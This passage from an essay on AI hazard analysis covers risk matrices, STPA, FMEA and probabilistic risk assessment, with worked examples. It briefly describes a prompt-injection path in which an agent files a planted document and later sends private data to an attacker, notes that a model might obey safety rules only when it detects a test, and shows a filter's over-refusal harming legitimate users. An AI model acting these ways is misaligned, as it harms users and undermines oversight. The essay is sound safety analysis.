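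3/10 × 1/4 = 3/40, or 7.5%.

By the military standard's numerical guide, this is level B. The developer then retrains the classifier on more images of dark skin, which reduces the misses to 1 in 10. The clinic has a second doctor check the photograph whenever the classifier calls a mole on dark skin benign, and now only 1 in 20 misses leads to late treatment:

1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200, or 0.5%.

This is level C, so the last cell of the row would read 2C.

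| New entry | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| More images of dark skin in the training data | Counts of images by skin tone and diagnosis, with biopsies to confirm the diagnoses |
| Misses fall to 1 in 10 | A test on patients from outside the training data, with separate results for each skin tone |
| A second doctor checks benign results, in a resilience role | A trial in which doctors see the classifier's wrong answers, and clinic records that show the checks take place |
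| Post-mitigation rating of 2C | Both measured rates, and a reason for keeping the severity at 2 |

Collecting this evidence is harder than filling in the cells. Suppose the test includes 100 cancers on dark skin and the classifier misses 10. Its true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Only those 10 missed cancers test whether the second doctor catches what the classifier misses. A doctor who fails to catch 1 in 5 such cancers would still catch all ten about one time in ten. With that failure rate, the classifier and the doctor would both miss 1/10 × 1/5, or 1 in 50, of the cancers, which puts the hazard back at 2B.

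The severity rating matters just as much. For an assessor who counts deaths, the same improvement would take the hazard from 1B to 1C, and the Codex analysis treats both as unacceptable. The clinic would have to stop using the classifier, whereas at 2C upper management could decide whether to keep using it.

Khlaaf gives an even stricter instruction, which is to add mitigations and recalculate until "all undesirable risk" has been eliminated. If "undesirable" has its 2022 meaning, a category 2 hazard remains undesirable until its likelihood falls below one in a million. No doctor meets that standard either, so a clinic that followed the rule literally could not use the classifier.

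A blunter mitigation would be to exclude dark skin from the operational design domain until the test results improve. Making the program refuse such photographs would be a design change, while a line in the manual would belong to the military standard's lowest-ranked group. Either way, patients with dark skin would lose any benefit the classifier brings. The Codex analysis counts denial of important services as a direct harm, so the exclusion would need its own row.

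### Too many combinations

Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category and consider the hazards that arise from their interaction. The applications, protected characteristics and assets alone give

17 × 19 × 7 = 2,261

combinations. With the 16 kinds of user and the 17 vectors there are 614,992. At one minute each, they would keep one person busy full-time for about five years, which is hardly a solution to the problem of having too much to assess.

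The largest reduction comes from Khlaaf's rule that each intended use gets a separate assessment. Fixing the application cuts 2,261 combinations to 133, and 614,992 to 36,176. She also has the team first choose a level of detail, such as the product specification, the architecture or day-to-day operation. A team that looks only at the classifier's training data has fixed the vector too, which leaves 2,128 combinations. If only four of the 16 kinds of user are involved with the product, 532 remain.

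At that point, it is better for a team to consider the options for one application one at a time, which makes 16 + 17 + 19 + 7 = 59 questions, and combine them only where an answer points to a hazard. A few meetings would be enough. This shortcut would find the skin-cancer hazard, because anyone who asks what could go wrong for people of different races will soon think of skin colour. It could miss a classifier that works on dark skin and on old skin but fails on skin that is both. The full list of 614,992 combinations could miss it too, because each contains only one protected characteristic.

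Khlaaf insists that assessors consider every subcategory, even one that does not look like a risk. A team assessing a program that examines the shape and colour of moles might drop race because it seems irrelevant, and would then lose the most important row in the table. Striking out a subcategory as "unlikely to matter" gives it a risk rating without any analysis, and that rating disappears from view along with the row. It is safer to strike out a subcategory only because of a fact about the deployment, such as "this product has no data labellers", and to write that fact down so that a colleague can check it.

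Khlaaf does not test whether assessors find more hazards with her categories than without them. Her three examples show that the categories can describe a hazard someone has already thought of, which is easier than finding a new one.

### Safety and doing what was intended

The template comes with an argument that safety is different from *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a *system requirement*, a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety engineers instead ask whether the system harms anything around it. A system can cause harm by failing to carry out its makers' intentions or by carrying them out. Treating alignment and safety as the same thing, she writes, has allowed developers to "abdicate safety".

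She illustrates this with a driverless car. One of its system requirements is to get into the appropriate lane before a turn, and a car can meet that requirement while forcing a motorcyclist off the road. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

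The skin-cancer classifier can fail in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the clinic orders a classifier that finds 95% of skin cancers. Of 1,000 patients with cancer, 950 have light skin and 50 have dark skin. The classifier finds 920 of the cancers on light skin and 35 of those on dark skin, 955 in total. It meets the clinic's requirement but misses 3 in 10 cancers on dark skin.

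The way researchers talk partly supports her complaint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that much AI safety research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as its working definition of alignment. It treats *assurance*, the work of determining whether a system performs as expected, as a broader process.

Alignment researchers can reply that careful definitions of alignment never equated it with safety. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Like a well-meaning human assistant, such an AI can still misunderstand an instruction or overlook a bad side effect. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) list misalignment as one of four areas of risk, beside misuse, mistakes and structural risks that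 no single actor causes. An AI that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake, and they recommend standard safety engineering for mistakes.

A better reply is that a safety requirement protects people only if the system follows it. In conventional software, a programmer can write the lane rule into the code. A large model learns its behaviour from data, and it might break the rule knowingly or follow it only when it detects a test. Alignment research aims to make models follow the rules people give them, including safety rules. Shah and colleagues add that if developers can align a model to any target they choose, governments can hold models to specifications too fuzzy to program.

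Misalignment also fits into a hazard table. Khlaaf and colleagues listed alignment as a hazard source in 2022 and derived their buggy-code row from it. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe research on *goal misgeneralisation* as a kind of hazard identification. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Khlaaf that AI safety is about preventing harm, but they object to making it a branch of safety engineering because that would exclude work such as proposals to license models by the computing power used in training.

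The reply does not resolve Khlaaf's worry. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary engineering to make *severe* harm from them very unlikely, where "severe" means harm to humanity as a whole. A missed skin cancer is a mistake on a much smaller scale, and a developer that planned its safety work only around misuse and misalignment might not include it in its risk assessment.

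In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) believe that a misaligned artificial general intelligence could be catastrophic, but they also see a substantial risk that people would use an aligned one to cause a catastrophe. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of such misuse.

Khlaaf overreaches when she calls alignment measures "subjective at best", because safety requirements also contain value judgements. People chose the figure of 2 metres per second squared and decided that the rule would not protect a speeding motorcyclist.

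A hazard table can also help with a problem in alignment research. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that unless developers specify their intentions in advance, they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, and misalignment becomes an explanation for every failure. A clinic that writes "misses cancers on dark skin" in its table before release cannot later say it had only average accuracy in mind.

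### Whether a general-purpose model can have a domain

The whole template depends on someone being able to state the domain. *Safe AI* (2022) raises the basic objection that traditional safety engineering assumes a well-defined operating context, while the main reason for using AI is to handle situations whose details nobody can know in advance. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also describes safety engineering practices as difficult to transfer to general-purpose AI.

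Khlaaf answers with an analogy from aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements. There is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle for every domain, and aviation safety has advanced without one. She thinks it would be equally unproductive to insist on assessing a general model for all conceivable tasks before assessing it for any one of them.

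This is convincing for a company that deploys a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system based on it. A hospital that uses a general model to build a tool for writing discharge letters can state who will use the tool, with which data and for what purpose, and can block other uses. Großmann's argument supports such limits. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and cites a 2026 proof that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify a model's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out assurance for the discharge-letter tool.

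The company that sells the general model is in a different position, because the model's application can change with every request. The seller may have little more than terms of use to keep customers inside the domain. It can also be harder to tell when a conversation has left the domain. A driverless car can detect rain and pull over, but a chatbot has to infer from the wording that a conversation about sleep has turned into one about an overdose, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

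Deliberate misuse is even harder to fit in, because a design domain covers only the uses that the maker intends. Missile guidance was one of the three published rows for Codex, but no maker of a coding assistant would list it as an intended use. Assessors who took "one assessment per intended use" literally would therefore never record that hazard. They can include it by treating departure from the domain as a trigger event, with one entry for how a user might leave the domain and another for how the company would notice. Khlaaf's approach allows this, since one purpose of her domains is to show how a system can "escape its designated safety envelope".

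*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes the argument for limits further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. For many safety-critical settings, it recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. The skin-cancer classifier already fits that advice because it does only one job. A company whose product sells because it does many jobs is unlikely to follow it. The company could still use the template for its riskiest applications and publish a list of the applications it has not assessed, so that a hospital or a bank would know when it had to do the assessment itself.

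## What a rating before and after mitigation can mean

The Codex table moves biased code from 2B to 2C, and that change determines whether OpenAI has to stop or may continue. The theory of risk matrices, most of which predates their use for AI, gives reasons to be cautious about reading these ratings as measurements.

### Why 2B is a label

Khlaaf refers to the "product" of a hazard's probability and its severity. If the probability were a number and the severity were measured in units such as dollars, their product would be an expected loss. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. But the rating 2B only identifies a cell in the grid, so it can't be calculated by multiplication.

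*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains the mistake by comparing types of scale. On a ratio scale, such as weight, 4 is twice as much as 2. An *ordinal scale*, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order, so adding or multiplying its numbers has no defined meaning. Severity categories and likelihood levels are ordinal. Some methods multiply these ranks anyway, including FMEA, which uses the product as a "risk priority number".

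The choice of numbers can then decide the ranking. Suppose a spelling error in a chatbot's answers has very high likelihood and very low severity, while a wrong delivery date has medium likelihood and low severity. If the five ranks on each scale are numbered 1 to 5, the spelling error scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the wrong date 3 × 2 = 6. Krisper also lists a scale on which each number is double the one before (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). On that scale the spelling error scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the wrong date 4 × 2 = 8, so the spelling error now ranks higher.

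The Codex analysis avoids this problem because it looks up each pair in a grid of decisions instead of multiplying, but a grid has other weaknesses.

### Coarse grades and reversed rankings

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of these grids. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he compared their ratings with quantitative risk, usually frequency multiplied by severity. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

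The dollar criteria in MIL-STD-882E make it easy to see why. The four hazards below are invented, and each destroys equipment without hurting anyone.

| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Cell | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | $100,000 | 1 in 900,000 | $0.11 | 3D | Medium |
| Burnt-out motor | $900,000 | 1 in 1,100 | $818 | 3D | Medium |
| Lost drone | $9 million | 1 in 1,500 | $6,000 | 2D | Medium |
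| Flooded store room | $120,000 | 1 in 80 | $1,500 | 3B | Serious |

The lens and the motor are in the same cell, but the motor's expected loss is more than 7,000 times as large. Cox calls this *range compression*. The flood in the store room has a higher risk level than the drone but a quarter of the drone's expected loss, so their ranking is reversed.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the 1993 edition of the military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as frequent. The small leak has negligible severity and is rated Medium, while the large one is rated High. Yet the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The comparison assumes that damage depends only on the total amount of fuel. If ten pounds at once would kill the fish in a stream and an ounce at a time would not, the matrix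 may have the order right.

Better borders between the cells would not remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. When severity is plotted on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, all hazards with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, because a rarer hazard must be more severe to have the same expected loss. The cell borders are horizontal and vertical lines, so they cannot follow that curve. As a result, hazards of equal risk end up in different cells, and some cells hold hazards with expected losses above and below that of the curve.

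A designer can still aim for what Cox calls *weak consistency*, which means that every hazard at the top level has a larger quantitative risk than every hazard at the bottom level. A top-level cell therefore cannot share an edge with a bottom-level cell. MIL-STD-882E is weakly consistent for financial losses, because a High hazard has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and a Low one less than $1,000. Its mistakes occur in the two levels between them. Many other matrices do worse. According to JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review coloured their cells inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

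Cox writes that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. In a simple example, the matrix has two rows and two columns, and both scales run from 0 to 1 with a border at 0.5. A hazard is high risk if both its values are above 0.5, low risk if both are below, and medium otherwise. If every hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, a hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, though its risk, the product of the two, is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, though its risk is 0.14. The same reversal holds for every pair of one medium and one low hazard, so tossing a coin to decide which was worse would be more accurate than using the matrix.

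Real hazards often follow this pattern, because people have already worked hard to make the worst ones rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Risks in the lowest category differed by a factor of a thousand, as Cox would expect. But the matrix did not reverse the order of the real infections across its categories. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only after they added four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

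Their data also show a weakness in this measure of risk. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and Epstein–Barr virus, a very common infection, a severity of 100. Multiplying these scores by frequency makes Epstein–Barr virus 900 times as great a risk as HIV. That result depends on somebody's judgement that one HIV infection is exactly 1,000 times as bad as one Epstein–Barr infection. Cox's test works well when harm is measured in money. To apply it to the harms in the Codex analysis, an assessor would first have to decide how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as one death.

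### Setting priorities and choosing who decides

Defenders of the matrix can answer that it is meant to guide decisions, not to calculate risk. Khlaaf uses the index to compare hazards and set the priority with which developers must control them. In the military standard, the index also determines who has to approve a risk. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Cox himself wants people to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements inside them, rather than ban them.

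The defence is strongest when the grid is used to choose who makes a decision. An organisation may want its most senior people to review anything that could kill, however rare, and a grid can include that rule where a product of two numbers cannot. A mistake in the middle of the grid then wastes some of a manager's time or sends a decision to someone slightly too junior. The lost drone, for example, would go to a lower official than the flooded store room, which is undesirable but tolerable.

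A rating is a weaker guide to priorities, which should also depend on what each repair costs and how much risk it removes. Suppose a company has $1 million to spend. Its one High hazard has an expected loss of $500,000 a year, and the only available repair costs $1 million and reduces that loss by $50,000 a year. It also has ten Medium hazards, each with an expected loss of $20,000 a year, and can eliminate any one of them for $100,000. If the company works down from the top of the matrix, it spends the whole budget on the High hazard and saves $50,000 a year, whereas eliminating the ten Medium hazards would save $200,000 a year for the same money.

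A rating cannot be defended as only a way to start a discussion when the rating itself is the decision. In the Codex scheme, a rating of 2B means stop.

### Leveson's objection to likelihood

Cox takes the severity and likelihood of a hazard as given and examines how the grid turns them into a rating. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, doubts that anyone knows the likelihood. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she argues that historical data describe old systems, whereas people usually build a new system because the old one no longer suffices. Even if a design stays the same, its users and surroundings change.

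Leveson's main example is an upgraded version of the Black Hawk, a US Army helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which puts it in the same cell as the weapons hazard in the Codex table. The assessment relied on backup hardware and rigorous software development. Backup hardware helps when a part wears out at random, but two computers with the same design error will both go wrong. Rigorous programming doesn't help much if the requirements are incomplete, which she regards as the usual cause of accidents involving software.

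The assessment also considered failures one at a time and often assumed that pilots would react correctly. Losing the altitude reading or the radio alone may be harmless on a clear day, but losing both in fog is dangerous. Leveson and her colleagues found realistic ways for all the supposedly improbable failures to occur. In another case, the operators of a naval vessel ignored a similar STPA study, and the ship collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson writes that the cause "sounds like" a scenario in the study.

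Leveson, who invented the competing method, STPA, calls her evidence anecdotal. She does not report how many of the scenarios STPA found never happened. Still, the cases show that a rating of "improbable" can mean the assessors left out the most likely causes.

She proposes that assessors rate hazards instead of the failures of individual parts, which Khlaaf's template already does. She would also have them replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls, rated from 1 to 4 on a scale much like the military standard's ranking of mitigations. A 1 means the designers can eliminate the cause, a 3 means the system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the damage, and a 4 means only training and procedures are available.

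For the buggy-code hazard in the Codex table, the tools that scan code for faults would get a 3 and the documentation a 4. Nobody would have to claim that the two together make harm ten times rarer. But a scanner that finds 99% of faults gets the same 3 as one that finds half. Leveson suggests grading how well each control works within its rank. Her team did this in a study of designs for crewed space missions by taking weighted averages of expert scores, which brings back the arithmetic on ranks that Krisper objects to. Unlike a likelihood letter, the scale does show whether the improvement depends on a design or on people following instructions.

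### When a better letter means less

A wide likelihood level can reward the wrong mitigation. In the example where Khlaaf rates biased output as Occasional, that level runs from 0.001 to 0.1. Two developers each add a mitigation:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Harms avoided per 10,000 uses | Change of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a thorough fix | 0.09 | 0.0011 | 889 | None |
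| Developer with a small fix | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 2 | Occasional to Remote |

The thorough fix removes almost 99% of the harm but leaves the letter rating unchanged, while the small fix removes only 18% and improves it. A company that wants its table to look good therefore has an incentive to look for hazards just above a border between ratings, whether or not they matter most.

The small fix would also be very hard to verify. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.0011 to 0.0009, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 390,000 trials before the change and as many after it. Showing that a harm belongs at a low probability level generally takes many trials. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials with no harmful result, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in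 a million, which is level E in the military standard, the tester needs about three million such trials, and they have to resemble real use.

An assessor can easily fix these problems by writing the estimated probability and its range beside the letter. A reader can then see, for example, that the probability fell from 0.09 to 0.0011 even though the rating stayed at "Occasional".

### Adding up the rows

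Suppose a company reduces every hazard in its table to 0.0009. Each row now has the level Remote. If there are a hundred rows and the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

Under the military standard's numerical guide, 8.6% is Probable, two levels above the rating of any single row. If all the hazards are Critical, every row is 2D, a Medium risk, but the chance of at least one critical harm belongs in 2B, a High risk that no cell in the table shows. An assessor can exploit this by splitting one hazard with a probability of 0.09 into a hundred narrow ones of 0.0009 each.

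The figure of 8.6% assumes that the hazards are independent. If all hundred have the same trigger, such as one faulty update, they may all occur together or not at all. The chance of any harm is then only 0.09%, but if harm did occur, the company would face a hundred harms on the same day. The expected number of harms is 0.09 in both cases. A table with separate rows doesn't show whether harms would occur separately or all at once, so somebody has to judge the rows together. The EU's draft standard on AI risk management treats this task as the evaluation of overall residual risk.

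### Mitigations that fail together

Dependence between the mitigations in a single row matters just as much. Suppose a chatbot has two filters against dangerous requests, and each misses 1 in 10. If their mistakes are independent, 1 dangerous request in 100 gets past both.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous requests use a code that neither filter can read. On the other 95%, each filter misses 1 in 19, and these mistakes are independent. Each filter still misses 1 in 10 overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But together they miss

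5% + 95% × (1/19)² ≈ 5.3%,

more than five times the figure that an assessor would get by multiplying. If the hazard started as 2B with a probability of 0.05, independent filters would bring it to 0.0005, or 2D. With the shared weakness it reaches only 0.0026, or 2C.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques have perfectly correlated failures and nine of them add no protection to the first. A weaker technique with different flaws can therefore add more protection than a stronger one with the same flaws. In the example, replacing one filter with a human check that misses 1 in 5 requests, independently of the remaining filter, would reduce the joint misses from 5.3% to 2%. As with the second doctor in the skin-cancer example, this can be tested only on cases that get past the first measure.

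### Mitigations that cause harm

A mitigation can also work as planned and still hurt people. For example, a medical chatbot might hold a million conversations about medicines each year, 100 of which end in serious harm because it recommends a dangerous dose. A filter reduces this to 20, and the assessor records an 80% improvement. But the filter also blocks answers to 50,000 people with legitimate questions. If 1 in 1,000 of them comes to serious harm because they got no answer, that adds 50 cases, and the total falls from 100 to 70. If 1 in 500 does, the total rises to 120, which is higher than it was without the filter.

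The post-mitigation rating for dangerous doses is correct in both versions, but the row for refused patients is missing. Leveson describes questions her team used to judge new tools for air traffic controllers, and they would suit this column of a hazard table well. They include whether a change introduces new kinds of failure, whether it disables existing safety measures, and whether it erodes the skills people need when the automation stops working.

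### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Krisper replaces matrices with full calculations using probabilities to avoid the matrices' faults. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, recommends a very simple numerical model or, if there is no time for one, plain expert judgement, which is at least more openly subjective than a matrix.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) is the established form of such calculations, in which engineers combine the probabilities of the events in a chain, as in the drain-cleaner example. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme and then spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a workbook for general-purpose AI.

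Assessors begin with a list of places to look for hazards. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* divides this list into four categories: what the system can do, what information it holds on dangerous subjects, what access and tools it has, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category has several levels of subcategories, ending in individual hazards. For every item, assessors ask what new harm would be possible if that ability or vulnerability reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. They consider harm from competence, such as skilful hacking, as well as harm from error.

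They then write out a path from the system to the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues describe one such path, a form of prompt injection, for an AI agent that can add documents to its own knowledge store. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the agent files it. During a later task, the agent retrieves the document and sends private data to the attacker.

Assessors rate each path for severity, from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), and for likelihood, from 0 to 8. The top likelihood band covers odds from even down to 1 in 10, and the bottom band covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. To choose a band, assessors can estimate the chance that the system has the ability, the chance that somebody misuses that ability if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. They can multiply these chances because each one assumes that the previous step has happened.

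For each path, the assessors record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. The published Codex table has no column for any of these. If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and estimate again, and the final report uses the highest remaining estimate.

The results go into a report card. A fixed table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the card shows the highest level in each part of the taxonomy and for the whole system. This table is a risk matrix, so Cox's objections to coarse cells still apply. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands deliberately, because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would imply more precision than anyone has. Reporting the maximum prevents an average from hiding a severe risk,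 but two systems whose highest level is 6 get the same overall level even if one has a single path at that level and the other has a hundred. A separate count of paths in each cell lets readers see the difference.

The accuracy of the estimates is unknown. The 2025 workbook was an early version in its first user tests. Specialists who reviewed the method liked its structure, but their approval is not evidence that two teams would reach the same rating or that either team would be right. According to Leveson, the few scientific evaluations of conventional PRA had poor results.

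### Where the probabilities come from

Other researchers estimate harm directly instead of using bands. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed a method at SaferAI, a research organisation, and tried it on cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They do this calculation twice, once without AI assistance and once with it.

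With invented figures, 200 criminal groups make 5 attempts each, 2% succeed, and a success costs the victim $3 million:

200 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million = $60 million a year.

AI then draws in 40 more groups, raises the attempts to 8 and the success rate to 3%:

240 × 8 × 0.03 × $3 million ≈ $173 million a year.

The damage has nearly tripled, although no single factor has doubled. An assessor who rated only the success rate would see it rise from 2% to 3% and assign level B both times.

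The figures for the world without AI come mostly from past incidents and published statistics. There is little data for the world with AI, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They pick tasks of increasing difficulty from a standard test of AI ability. For each task, they ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step of an attack if it had access to a model for which that was the hardest task it could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field of attack.

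To save time, Murray and colleagues also have a language model play five cybersecurity experts and average its answers. The model's estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two human groups. Its estimates from two different tests of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, which suggests they are consistent, but they could still be wrong. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to a set of attack scenarios and compares the human and machine estimates of total risk.

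To test whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the true value. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overrate a danger because of a recent, well-publicised failure.

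The method can represent some of the dependence that a hazard table leaves out. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller can connect them all to one shared cause. But Murray and colleagues do not model how a higher success rate might attract more attackers, and they set the probability of unforeseen routes to success at zero for simplicity. They expect to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. Rozell adds, from research on terrorism, that attackers may learn what the defenders have assessed and choose something else.

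The advantage of a numerical forecast is that people can test it publicly against yearly statistics, which they can't do with a rating such as 2C. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the statistics don't change, its makers have to explain why.

A hazard table can use ranges, the most useful part of these models, without adopting the rest. Suppose the assessors of biased code put its probability before mitigation between 2% and 10%, and believe that the mitigations make it between 2 and 20 times rarer. The probability after mitigation is then between 0.1% and 5%, which covers all of level C and part of level B. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a value from each range at random, divides the probability by the reduction, and repeats this thousands of times. If equal ratios within each range are equally likely, about 65% of the results fall in 2C and 35% in 2B. The hazard would then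 have roughly a one-in-three chance of still being in 2B, the cell where OpenAI is supposed to stop under the Codex scheme.

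## Experiments and interviews on how people analyse hazards

Assessors can estimate a range of probabilities for a hazard such as biased code only if someone has thought of it. It therefore matters whether two competent people who examine the same system would list the same hazards and rate them alike. Most experiments on this question concern brakes, trains and hospital drugs. The research on AI consists mainly of interviews, worked examples and trials in which language models do the analysis.

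### FMEA and fault trees

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, divide it into five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. Write down what each part is supposed to do.
3. Ask how each part could fail (its *failure modes*), why, and what would follow.
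4. Score each failure for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
5. Choose measures to prevent the failures or limit their effects.

A hypothetical tool ranks job applicants for a large employer. The part that reads CVs may misread a two-column CV, so that an experienced applicant seems to have no experience and no recruiter calls her. On scales from 1 to 10, an analyst might score this failure 7 for severity, 4 for probability and 9 for difficulty of detection, because nobody looks at the bottom of the list. The risk priority number is 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 out of a possible 1,000. Krisper's objection to multiplying ranks also applies here.

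A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one bad outcome and asks which combinations of events would produce it, then repeats the question for each event until the answers are basic. For the outcome "no recruiter sees a qualified applicant", the tree might be:

(the tool misreads the CV OR scores it too low) AND nobody checks low-ranked applicants.

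Two minimal combinations produce the outcome: a misread CV with no check, and a low score with no check. Adding a check would therefore block both.

### Whether FMEA suits AI

Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits hardware, which fails at random and at measured rates, whereas software fails because of its design. For example, if two parts of a program can corrupt a value by changing it at the same moment, only a redesign removes the fault. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it can miss harm from the behaviour of the whole system. Khlaaf thinks both problems are worse for machine-learning models, which are larger and less predictable than ordinary programs. She accepts FMEA for component defects, as part of a broader assessment.

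People who use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for software and AI in effect define "failure" more broadly than breakage. Sulaman and colleagues explain that a failure in software FMEA can be a component that keeps running but behaves incorrectly, and that analysts can judge the probability of failure from the component's complexity. Hospitals apply FMEA to steps in patient care, such as writing a prescription. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes an FMEA in its procedure for auditing AI inside a company.

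This is a reasonable defence of FMEA for finding hazards. The CV reader's trouble with two columns is a design fault that an analyst can find by going through the tool part by part. But the probability score of 4 isn't based on a measured failure rate, so that half of Khlaaf's objection stands. Her point about the whole system also stands, and STPA is supposed to do better there.

### STPA on a tool that ranks job applicants

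Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to something else and receives information back. Analysts using STPA look for commands that would be dangerous, then for reasons a controller might give them.

The analysis starts with *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. For the ranking tool, one loss is that a qualified applicant misses a job for an irrelevant reason. Another is that the employer breaks discrimination law.

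The next step is to name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system. One hazard is that qualified applicants rank so low that no recruiter reads their applications. The system can stay in that state for months before anyone is harmed, for example while there are no vacancies, and somebody could still notice and correct it in that time.

The analysts then draw the *control structure*, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. A simple version has three controllers.

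| Controller | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel manager | Sets the tool's criteria for a job | How quickly the company fills its vacancies |
| Ranking tool | Ranks the applicants | Whom the recruiters invite |
| Recruiter | Invites applicants to interview | How the interviews go |

The last column already shows a gap, because none of the three learns anything about the applicants whom nobody invited.

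For each command, the analysts consider four kinds of *unsafe control action*, which Google's reliability engineers described in an article that USENIX, an association for computing professionals, published in December 2024. For the command "rank the applicants", the analysts might list the following.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The tool gives no rank to an applicant whose CV it cannot read |
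| The controller gives a wrong or inadequate command | The tool ranks an applicant low because she took a year of parental leave |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The tool ranks applicants before the closing date, and the recruiter fills every interview slot |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The tool still applies last year's criteria after the job has changed |

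The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. The engineers' article lists four places to look for causes: the controller's own behaviour, the feedback it gets, the route its command takes, and the thing it controls.

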